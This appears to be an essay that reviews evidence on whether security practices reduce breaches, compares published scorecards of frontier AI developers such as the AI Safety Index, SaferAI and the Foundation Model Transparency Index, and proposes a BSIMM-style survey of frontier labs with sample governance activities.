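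In a version of the analysis that measured investment in money, each additional unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower rate of breaches (a hazard ratio of 0.960, where 1 means no effect). The uncertainty range for that reduction was about 1% to 7%. Reactive investment had no detectable effect (0.998). Where a law applied, the estimated benefit of proactive investment shrank to about 1% per unit. Hospitals may put less effort into using a product well when they buy it because they have to. If so, two organisations that both answer yes on a scorecard could be getting quite different results.

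Other research on hospitals was less encouraging. *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* (Roddel, 2018) reports that Corey Angst of the University of Notre Dame and others found that doing more to guard against attacks did not necessarily lead to fewer breaches. They counted a different set of security products than Kwon and Johnson did, which may explain some of the disagreement.

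**Insurance claims.** Insurers and brokers have better data on losses than most academics. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched the answers that the insurance broker's clients gave on a security questionnaire to claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, it divided the probability of an incident among firms without the measure by the probability among firms with it. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the measure were twice as likely to have an incident.

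Hardening, which here meant using tools that automatically enforce secure settings across a company's systems, had the highest ratio, at 5.58. Restricting administrator rights on employees' computers was second (2.92), and advanced security software on those computers was third (2.23). But Marsh McLennan looked at each measure separately. A firm that hardens its systems probably does many other things well, so the ratio for hardening probably includes the effects of those other practices.

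A later result from the same company illustrates the problem. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Rehearsals may help a firm contain an intrusion before it becomes serious, but they mainly prepare it for what happens after attackers get in. Other differences between firms that rehearse and firms that don't therefore probably explain much of the 13%.

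*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) brings together 18 studies of this sort, 11 from industry and seven from academia. It ranks reducing the number of ways into a network first and installing security updates quickly second. It also describes how much of the risk comes from factors outside security teams' control. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Larger organisations present more targets and can also afford more security activities, so a simple comparison could make those activities look useless or even harmful.

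The review's broadest conclusion is that how an organisation implements a measure matters more than whether it has the measure. The clearest example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It cut the risk of compromise by 99% for individual Microsoft accounts. Among Marsh McLennan's clients, however, requiring it only for administrators was associated with slightly more incidents (a ratio of 0.85). Firms that required it for all three of administrators, remote logins and their most sensitive data did better (a ratio of 1.44). If a survey's only question were "Do you use multi-factor authentication?", both groups of firms would answer yes.

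Research on open-source packages comes closest to BSIMM's subject because it compares developers' practices with the vulnerabilities in their software. OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool, checks a project's public code repository for practices such as code review and scores the project from 0 to 10.

The first results were the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, studied 2,422 packages and found that each extra point in a package's score went with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The score explained only 4% of the variation, and the association doesn't necessarily mean that the practices made packages less secure. Popular packages attract more people looking for flaws, and careful teams may find and report more of their own. The sample also included only packages with at least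 one reported vulnerability, so it left out any that good practices had kept completely free of them.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tried again with 146,951 packages. This time they counted vulnerabilities that were still open and accounted for each project's size, age, popularity and number of contributors. When they matched packages with similar characteristics, those with above-median scores had 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities; the average across all packages was 16.4. But the higher-scoring packages also took about 75 days longer to replace components with known vulnerabilities. The average replacement time was 1,085 days, and data existed for only 15% of the packages.

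Even the favourable result needs caution. The overall score includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities, so a package with many of them automatically scores lower. The analysis of individual practices avoids this circularity, but in that analysis packages with a declared licence also had fewer vulnerabilities. A licence sets out who may use the code and does nothing to make it safer. It is more likely a sign of a well-kept project, and the same could be true of some of the security practices. Code review was associated with more vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams suggest that this is because reviewers find them.

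Some security practices probably reduce harm, particularly those with an obvious mechanism, such as installing updates quickly. There is much less evidence that a higher total leads to better outcomes, and none of these studies was a randomised experiment.

### Is the most common activity the most valuable?

Weir and colleagues sidestepped this problem. They inferred from the popularity of the 12 activities in their list that these probably offer the best value for money, and advised practitioners to concentrate on them. The inference has some merit, since large firms with experienced security staff presumably don't keep paying for obviously useless activities.

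But firms have other reasons to adopt an activity. It may be cheap, a regulator or customer may demand it, or it may produce results that are easy to show to a budget committee. The paper itself says that prevention is the hardest kind of activity to justify commercially, because nobody can point to attacks that never happened, and that firms may therefore adopt it late even though academic research favours it. Only two of the 12 most-used activities are prevention. If firms neglect prevention because its benefits are hard to see, an activity's popularity is a poor guide to its value.

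The insurance data allow a rough test of the deduction, because Marsh McLennan published both the incident ratio and the adoption rate for the same ten measures.

| Measure | Incident ratio (without / with) | Firms that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Restrict administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
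| Security operations centre with basic capabilities | 2.19 | 88% |
| Aim to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Send staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Detect or block intrusions on the network | 1.67 | 88% |
| Aim to fix critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Open email attachments in isolation before delivery | 1.56 | 75% |
| Security operations centre with advanced capabilities | 1.56 | 85% |

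The more common measures are not generally the more valuable ones. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Without hardening, which tops both columns, it is about −0.2. Fake phishing emails, for example, are nearly four times as common as fixing high-severity flaws within a week, but have a lower ratio.

Ten measures are too few for a firm conclusion. Because these ten had the strongest ratios of all the questions, the list also leaves out any measures that are both rare and useless. The ratios have the weaknesses already described, and the one for hardening depends on the 4% of firms that lacked it. The table shows that the deduction can fail badly for individual measures, such as restricting administrator rights, which only about a third of firms do, but it doesn't prove that popularity and value are unrelated.

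Better evidence would require firms to disclose how well their measures work, and the people who hold this information may not want to share it. An interviewee in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), a study of how insurers assess their clients, pointed out that such data could expose poor performance by security managers, who are the people insurers usually deal with.

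## What existing scorecards of AI developers measure

Unlike software firms before BSIMM, AI developers are already the subject of several published comparisons, produced by non-profits, universities and an intergovernmental organisation. Some grade companies against a view of what they should do, while others only describe what companies do. Most examine documents, such as published policies, rather than conduct.

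### Grades for safety as a whole

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models and how well it protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public: policies, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and system cards, in which developers describe a model's capabilities and limitations. Five companies also answered a 35-question survey.

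Seven outside experts then graded the companies. The indicators fall into six domains, and each expert gave letter grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), in the domains they knew well. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
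|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
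| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their preparations for future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute writes that no company scored above a C- there, but its table shows no grade above a D+.

These grades are hard to trace back to anything a company did. The experts graded whole domains and could weight each indicator as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A reader can look up the evidence on Meta's payments to outside testers but can't work out how much the payments affected its D+ for risk assessment. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are all Chinese companies without a published safety framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek got an F. There may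 be a good reason for the difference, but a reader can't learn it from the grades alone.

The domains also combine very different things. "Current harms" covers models' scores on safety benchmarks, the company's incident record and its work for the military. "Information sharing" includes whether the company completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could test its models thoroughly and still lose marks because it disagrees with that statement. The effect is probably small, since the survey and the statement are two of ten indicators in one domain, but a survey of practice would have to separate opinions from activities.

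Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. An expert who expects disaster may give every company low marks, but has no obvious reason to grade OpenAI above Google DeepMind.

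Fixed weights make a score easier to examine. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies in seven categories and published each category's weight, from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 27% overall, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

Because the weights are public, anyone can calculate how many points each category contributed. Safety research, weighted at 14%, supplied about 9.5 of Anthropic's 27 points and nearly 4 of Meta's 5. Someone who thinks publishing research has little to do with keeping a company's own models safe could remove this category, which would leave Meta with less than one point.

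Stein-Perlman announced the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote of its totals, "I don't feel great about the numbers," though he thought them much better than nothing. He described the site as mostly a collection of information and last updated it in September 2025.

The Future of Life Institute left out how much companies invest in protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. AI Lab Watch did score preparation for extreme security threats, with a weight of 12%, and no company scored more than 5% on it. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a low score reflects weak security or strong security that the company hasn't disclosed.

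### What safety frameworks promise

Other comparisons avoid this problem by judging only what companies have written down. In autumn 2023, researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared the policies leading companies published for the Bletchley Park AI summit with practices the British government had recommended. Few companies had a safety framework at the time, but 12 had one by the end of 2025.

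Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework clearly states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, even if only in words rather than numbers. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, then 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% as the detail increases, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

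Two researchers first scored different parts of the list, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the exact sentence it disputes, which it can't do with the Future of Life Institute's grades.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly by design, because the criteria describe what a mature high-risk industry would do. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't mean it does a third of what is necessary to be safe. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study discloses this, and readers can use the published reasoning to check whether it affected G42's score.

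Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Experts still set the criteria, but the ceiling depends only on what companies have already put in writing. The gap is largest in risk governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%.

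METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same 12 companies without grading them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists nine elements and names the companies whose policies contain each one. All 12 policies include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven include security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model would need new protections), nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine specify when to test models. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to testing that brings out a model's full capabilities.

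METR doesn't add up the elements for each company, but the sums are easy to compare with the grades from SaferAI.

| Company | Elements in its policy, from METR's list (of 9) | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
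| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The companies fall in much the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. Nine yes-or-no judgements per company produced a ranking close to the one from 65 graded criteria, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use BSIMM's simple scoring. But the count doesn't distinguish between the top six companies, whose SaferAI scores range from 18% to 34%.

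The elements are too broad for that. For instance, METR found accountability in all 12 policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven companies 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. BSIMM dealt with a similar problem by treating security checkpoints and their enforcement as separate activities. A longer list of narrow items would probably work here too.

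Neither study examined whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Conversely, a company with strong internal practices but a short policy would score badly. A company can also satisfy a criterion with a poor process, for example by setting a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model never reaches it.

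Frameworks also change quickly, so METR's counts may already be out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that both studies used, and the Future of Life Institute reports that four companies, including Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index also relies on published information, but it measures how much companies publish about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

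The team asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven of the 13 did, and the team compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. It used AI agents to look for relevant documents and manually checked everything the agents found.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, and for some companies it clearly has. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, and it no longer does. But the fall in the average exaggerates the change, partly because four of the 13 companies were new to the index, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly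 half of the drop. The team also rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet.

BSIMM has the same problem when firms join or leave. The problem is worse in a survey of a dozen companies, where each new company can move the average by several points.

Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

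A company earns points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. For example, it gets the point for revealing how much energy it used to train a model, however high the figure is. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that outsiders can learn a lot about how IBM builds its models, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. Disclosure still helps a practice survey because it leaves assessors with fewer questions to ask.

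The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, does something similar for the period after release. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) tracks the progress of 13 organisations in publicly documenting the effects of their models. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the transparency report covers four practices, including sharing usage information and reporting incidents, and the researchers reviewed more than 150 documents.

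### Companies' accounts of themselves

The reports that companies write for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, mainly cover internal practice. Companies answer 39 open-ended questions on topics such as how they identify risks, handle incidents and organise oversight. The OECD runs the scheme and publishes the answers without scoring them.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, reports that many organisations use red teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses), that developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds, and that mainly larger firms are trying out watermarks for AI-generated content. A practice survey should collect facts like these, but "many" doesn't give an adoption rate, so a company that reads the summary can't tell whether it is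 in the majority.

Counting would be difficult with reports like these. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 of them, ranging from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused more on its models. Eighteen of the organisations were large, but three had fewer than ten employees. A tiny consultancy that doesn't mention capability thresholds probably has no use for them, whereas the same omission by a frontier developer would be worrying.

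The OECD (2026) tried to fix some of these problems with a second version in May 2026, which has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications and deploy them. More than 50 organisations have promised to report, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris public transport operator. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the next analysis will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026. The separate questions should make model developers easier to compare with one another, although their answers will still be self-reports.

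Larger surveys are even less informative about frontier developers. Reuel and colleagues questioned 1,000 organisations in 20 industries for a 2024 study of how mature their responsible AI practices were, and the consultancy McKinsey regularly asks managers across the economy how their companies use AI. Ten frontier developers would have made up only 1% of the 2024 study's sample and hardly affected its averages. Most of the companies in such surveys use AI that someone else built. A bank that buys a chatbot has no training run to halt and no model weights to protect, so its answers are little evidence of whether OpenAI does either.

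### Where the rankings agree

Four of the exercises produce rankings, and all four cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table includes only these five companies and ranks them against each other.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | AI Lab Watch | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
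| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in all four scorecards, which is more agreement than might be expected given how different their subjects are. But the scorecards are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied some of the evidence, and it used AI Lab Watch's records of published safety research. All four also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes a lot about safety and writes it well could score higher in all of them than a company that does the same work but publishes less about it.

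The largest disagreement is over Meta and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead by one percentage point. They explain that Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model could cause a catastrophe and about monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counted risk assessments and published research, where Google DeepMind was far ahead. A company can have a mediocre policy and a good research department, so both results can be right.

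Microsoft's standing also varies with what is measured. It scored 3% on AI Lab Watch, the same as xAI, but its framework scored only two points below Google DeepMind's. DeepSeek ranked below xAI in the Future of Life Institute's index but had more than twice xAI's score for transparency.

A company's ranking depends a good deal on whether the scorecard covers its promises, disclosures or research. Readers can't see this from an overall grade, but a list of activities would at least show them which of these a company is good at.

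### What companies object to

Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. Mistral releases open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and run themselves. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

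The objection has some merit. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (training it further on their own data). A company that releases a model's weights has very little control over this. A low mark for such a company reflects its decision to release the weights rather than carelessness, although people who think open release is itself dangerous will consider the mark deserved.

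But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's grades, because an open-weight developer can publish a safety framework, test its models before release and protect whistleblowers as easily as any other developer. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and had not published one.

Open developers do badly on some scorecards, but in the transparency index, the five companies whose main model was open had a higher average score than the eight whose main model was closed. The closed group included Mistral, whose score had fallen by more than two-thirds in a year.

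According to the OECD, participants in the Hiroshima process "strongly object" to any ranking of their reports because it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This argument is plausible, although companies that expect to rank low have an interest in making it. A company that admits a weakness in a voluntary report would score lower than one that leaves out the same weakness. The drop in participation in the transparency index would fit this explanation, but companies may have had other reasons, such as the work involved. BSIMM avoids the problem by keeping scorecards confidential.

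### How close any of them comes to BSIMM

The next table sorts the exercises by the two questions from the start of the section.

| Exercise | Grades or describes? | Documents or conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Grades | Both, but mostly through documents |
| AI Lab Watch | Grades | Both, through public information |
| Cambridge review, 2023 | Grades | Documents |
| Stelling and colleagues | Grades | Documents |
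| METR | Describes | Documents |
| Wan and colleagues | Grades | Disclosure |
| Partnership on AI | Measures progress on four practices | Disclosure |
| Hiroshima process reports | Describes | Conduct, as told by the company |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | Grades | Conduct, as told by the company |
| McKinsey's surveys | Describes | Conduct, as told by the company |

BSIMM describes what companies do, and its assessors judge this for themselves through interviews. None of these scorecards of AI developers does that. The Future of Life Institute tries to assess conduct, and its grades for risk assessment are supposed to reflect tests that companies have carried out rather than promises. But it usually learns about those tests from the companies' own publications, and it acknowledges having to assume that official reports are truthful.

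METR comes closest in form. It identified common elements in companies' written policies and counted how many policies contained each one, much as McGraw and his colleagues did with their interview notes. Unlike BSIMM, it also names the companies behind each count. But it has only nine elements, compared with BSIMM's 128 activities, and a list of common elements leaves out the rare practices that BSIMM records at level 3. More importantly, METR counts commitments, which is like surveying which software firms have a written security policy.

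The Hiroshima reports are closer in subject, because they cover how companies organise their work as well as what they publish. If the OECD replaced the open questions with specific activities, limited the comparison to frontier developers and sent someone to check the answers, the result would look quite like BSIMM. Checking the answers would be the hardest change to arrange, since the scheme is voluntary and treats the reports as good-faith contributions.

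No explicit proposal for a BSIMM-style survey of frontier developers seems to be well known. Several published models have similar names but a different purpose. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) bases a maturity model on the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The model therefore measures how far organisations fall short of recommended practices, which makes it similar to SAMM. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) is a roadmap for companies building an AI security programme, not a record of what other companies do.

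*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, announces a minimum standard that contains only defences AI developers already use. In that respect it is closer to BSIMM.

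## Choosing which developers to survey and which activities to count

Anyone designing a survey of frontier AI developers has to decide which organisations to include, what counts as one organisation, and which activities to look for. A poor choice would be harder to correct later than in BSIMM, which grew from nine firms to more than a hundred, because there may never be a hundred frontier developers.

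### Three possible populations

| Population | Likely size | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers only | About 10 | Nearly every activity applies to every company | A single company moves an adoption rate by 10 percentage points |
| All companies that train large models | Probably several dozen | Steadier percentages, and a view of how practices spread to smaller developers | Many have no model capable enough to need the strictest precautions |
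| Companies that build on others' models | Thousands | Enough for random sampling and comparisons between industries | They have no training runs and often no model weights, so much of the list doesn't apply |

The middle option could produce misleading averages. Suppose eight of ten frontier developers require two people to approve any copying of model weights, and three of 30 smaller developers do. The combined adoption rate is 11 out of 40, or 28%, which describes neither group. A frontier developer without the rule would seem to be in the majority, when it is one of only two in its group.

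A frontier developer could learn little about its competitors from the averages in the broadest surveys. Dotan and colleagues, for example, cite research from 2022 in which 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, staff or public advocacy, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% kept a log of incidents.

Frontier developers alone are therefore the best starting point. The survey could add smaller developers later as a separate group, much as BSIMM publishes separate counts by industry.

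A survey needs a rule for deciding which developers are at the frontier, and the obvious one, computing power, works badly. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the law's duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above that computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. A survey that relied on Epoch AI's estimates would have left out Anthropic and Google. The estimates were probably incomplete, because Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names Anthropic among the developers that must register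 under New York's law, which has the same threshold.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* also reports a worry that companies may stay just below a threshold to avoid the law. A voluntary survey gives them less reason to do so. The legal definition may also change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices the state has to make.

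The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly by capability. It checked the Arena leaderboard of AI models on 11 April 2026, then considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems and whether North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

A practice survey should copy this grace period, which stops adoption rates from jumping whenever a company drops on a leaderboard. The regional quota is harder to justify, since it can bring in a company that isn't at the frontier. Leaderboards also miss models that a company uses only internally. A workable rule might be to include any developer that had a leading model on a public ranking in the past 12 months, or that confirms it is using one internally, and to keep that developer for one edition after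 it stops qualifying.

### Company, laboratory or model release

The institute's nine "companies" include a whole company (Meta), a laboratory inside a company (Google DeepMind) and a business division (Alibaba Cloud). A survey that covers only the named unit can miss safety work done elsewhere in the group. The institute describes Alibaba's safety strategy as having two layers, one run by the team that builds its Qwen models and the other by the Alibaba security team. An assessor who visited only the Qwen team would miss the second layer. Similarly, if Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, had a board committee on AI risk, such a survey would not credit the laboratory with it.

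A survey's result can change depending on whether it counts companies or model releases. For example, nine of ten developers might each release two models in a year, with outside experts testing all 18 before release, while the tenth releases 12 models without any outside testing. The survey would then find outside testing at 90% of developers but for 60% of releases.

| Unit | Calculation | Adoption rate for outside testing |
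|---|---|---|
| Company | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Model release | 18 of 30 | 60% |

Both figures are correct. Someone about to use a new model may care more about the second, but that figure makes outside testing look inconsistent across the industry when only one developer neglects it. Counting releases also leaves out the months when employees use a model before customers can. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so it has separate provisions for this internal use.

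Dotan and colleagues let assessors score either each AI system separately or the organisation as a whole. That flexibility suits a company assessing itself, but two companies that chose differently would be hard to compare.

For a survey of ten developers, the company is the best unit. It should include the whole corporate group, with credit for work done anywhere in the group as long as it covers the frontier models. For activities tied to particular models, the simplest rule is that the company must have carried them out for every frontier model in the past 12 months. A company that tested seven of its eight models would get a zero. This is harsh, but if one test were enough, a company could earn the credit by testing only its least worrying model.

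### Drawing the list from interviews

BSIMM based its twelve headings on its creators' knowledge of the field, and the designers of an AI survey would have to start in much the same way. They can reduce the influence of their assumptions by asking open questions first and changing the headings when the answers don't fit.

With only ten developers, the first group might be four or five chosen to differ from one another, perhaps an independent company, a laboratory inside a large corporation, a developer of open-weight models and a Chinese firm. The survey should ask people to describe what happened with their latest model from the decision to train it until a month after its release, including who did what, who could have stopped it and what went wrong. Asking "What are your safety practices?" would invite them to recite the company's safety framework.

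As in the first BSIMM study, the interviewers would merge their notes into one list. Each entry would be a short phrase with a verb, such as "rehearse withdrawing a model". If two assessors could not judge an entry in the same way, the interviewers would rewrite it or, as with "takes safety seriously", drop it. They would then return to the first group with the finished list, so that every company answered the same questions.

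Dotan and colleagues applied a similar test to wording. Their questionnaire asks whether the company regularly evaluates and documents bias, rather than using claims like "Our AI systems are fair." An assessor would still need to know how often "regularly" means. But they took their 60 statements, grouped into nine topics, from the NIST framework's recommendations rather than from watching companies. They then tried the model out on start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts.

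Dotan and colleagues had two good reasons for starting from a recognised standard. Companies can relate the results to regulation more easily, and the choice of what counts as good AI governance is political, so they did not want technology companies to make it alone. The second reason is also a serious objection to a list drawn from observation, because if ten developers supply every item, they also determine what the public compares them on. The drawback of the prescriptive approach is that a useful activity missing from the standard is not counted. Dotan and colleagues also criticise earlier maturity models for assuming that all organisations develop in the same order, an assumption that a plain count of activities does not need. Microsoft's model, for instance, puts support from senior management last, although in small firms the founder often starts the work.

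### What 51 experts thought laboratories should do

The best-known list of practices for frontier developers came from a survey of expert opinion. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (*New Survey*, 2023) ran it in April and May 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They asked 92 experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI laboratories should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement and fewer than 5% disagreed.

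*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) suggests that abstract wording contributed to this agreement. Respondents can easily support "appropriate safety restrictions" without deciding what they are. They also took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey, or roughly 15 seconds per answer.

Agreement was a poor guide to what laboratories did at the time. For example, 98% of the experts agreed that laboratories should commission outside audits of their models before deployment. The researchers found that OpenAI had announced plans to do so, but they saw no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The experts also supported a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, but as far as the researchers could tell from public information, the laboratories had none of these. Yet employees of AI laboratories agreed with the statements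 more strongly on average than academics did.

Some of the experts' priorities have also become outdated. Treating internal use of a model as carefully as a public release ranked 45th out of 50 statements. Two years later, California required large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. A survey limited to the top 40 statements would have left out this practice.

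### Twelve sample activities

The activities below are example entries drawn from the GovAI statements, the Future of Life Institute's indicators and SB 53, so a first round of interviews would probably replace several of them. A "frontier model" is any model that helped the company qualify for the survey. All periods refer to the 12 months before the assessment unless the table gives another.

| Area | Activity | An assessor counts it as observed if |
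|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks before a major training run | Staff wrote an assessment before the latest run began, and a named manager approved it |
| Risk assessment | Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Staff tested every frontier model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and recorded the results before release |
| Safeguards | Pay outsiders to find ways around safeguards | A programme has been open for at least six months, covers misuse of the model as well as ordinary software bugs, and has published its payments |
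| Safeguards | Retest after significant updates | A written rule defines a significant update, and staff repeated the safety tests for every update that met it |
| Security of model weights | Track every copy of the weights | An inventory includes copies held by cloud providers, and staff checked it against actual storage in the past three months |
| Security of model weights | Require two people to approve copying | The system blocks any transfer out of the secure environment without a second approval, even for administrators |
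| Internal deployment | Assess risks before wide internal use | Staff completed an assessment of every frontier model before employees outside its development team could use it |
| Internal deployment | Monitor AI agents that work inside the company | Agents able to change code or reach model weights leave logs, and a named team investigates alerts within a set time |
| Governance | Give someone independent the power to stop a release | A written rule names the person or group, and the chief executive cannot overrule them without the board |
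| Governance | Audit compliance with the safety framework | A team independent of senior management completed an audit and reported it to the board |
| Incident response | Rehearse withdrawing a model | Staff practised shutting down or restricting a model in use and recorded how long it took |
| Incident response | Report serious incidents to a public authority | Staff reported every incident that met the survey's definition within 72 hours, or had a named person and a working channel ready if there were none |

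Even the leading companies probably differ on some of these activities. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate internal-deployment risks before broad internal use rather than after, and to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

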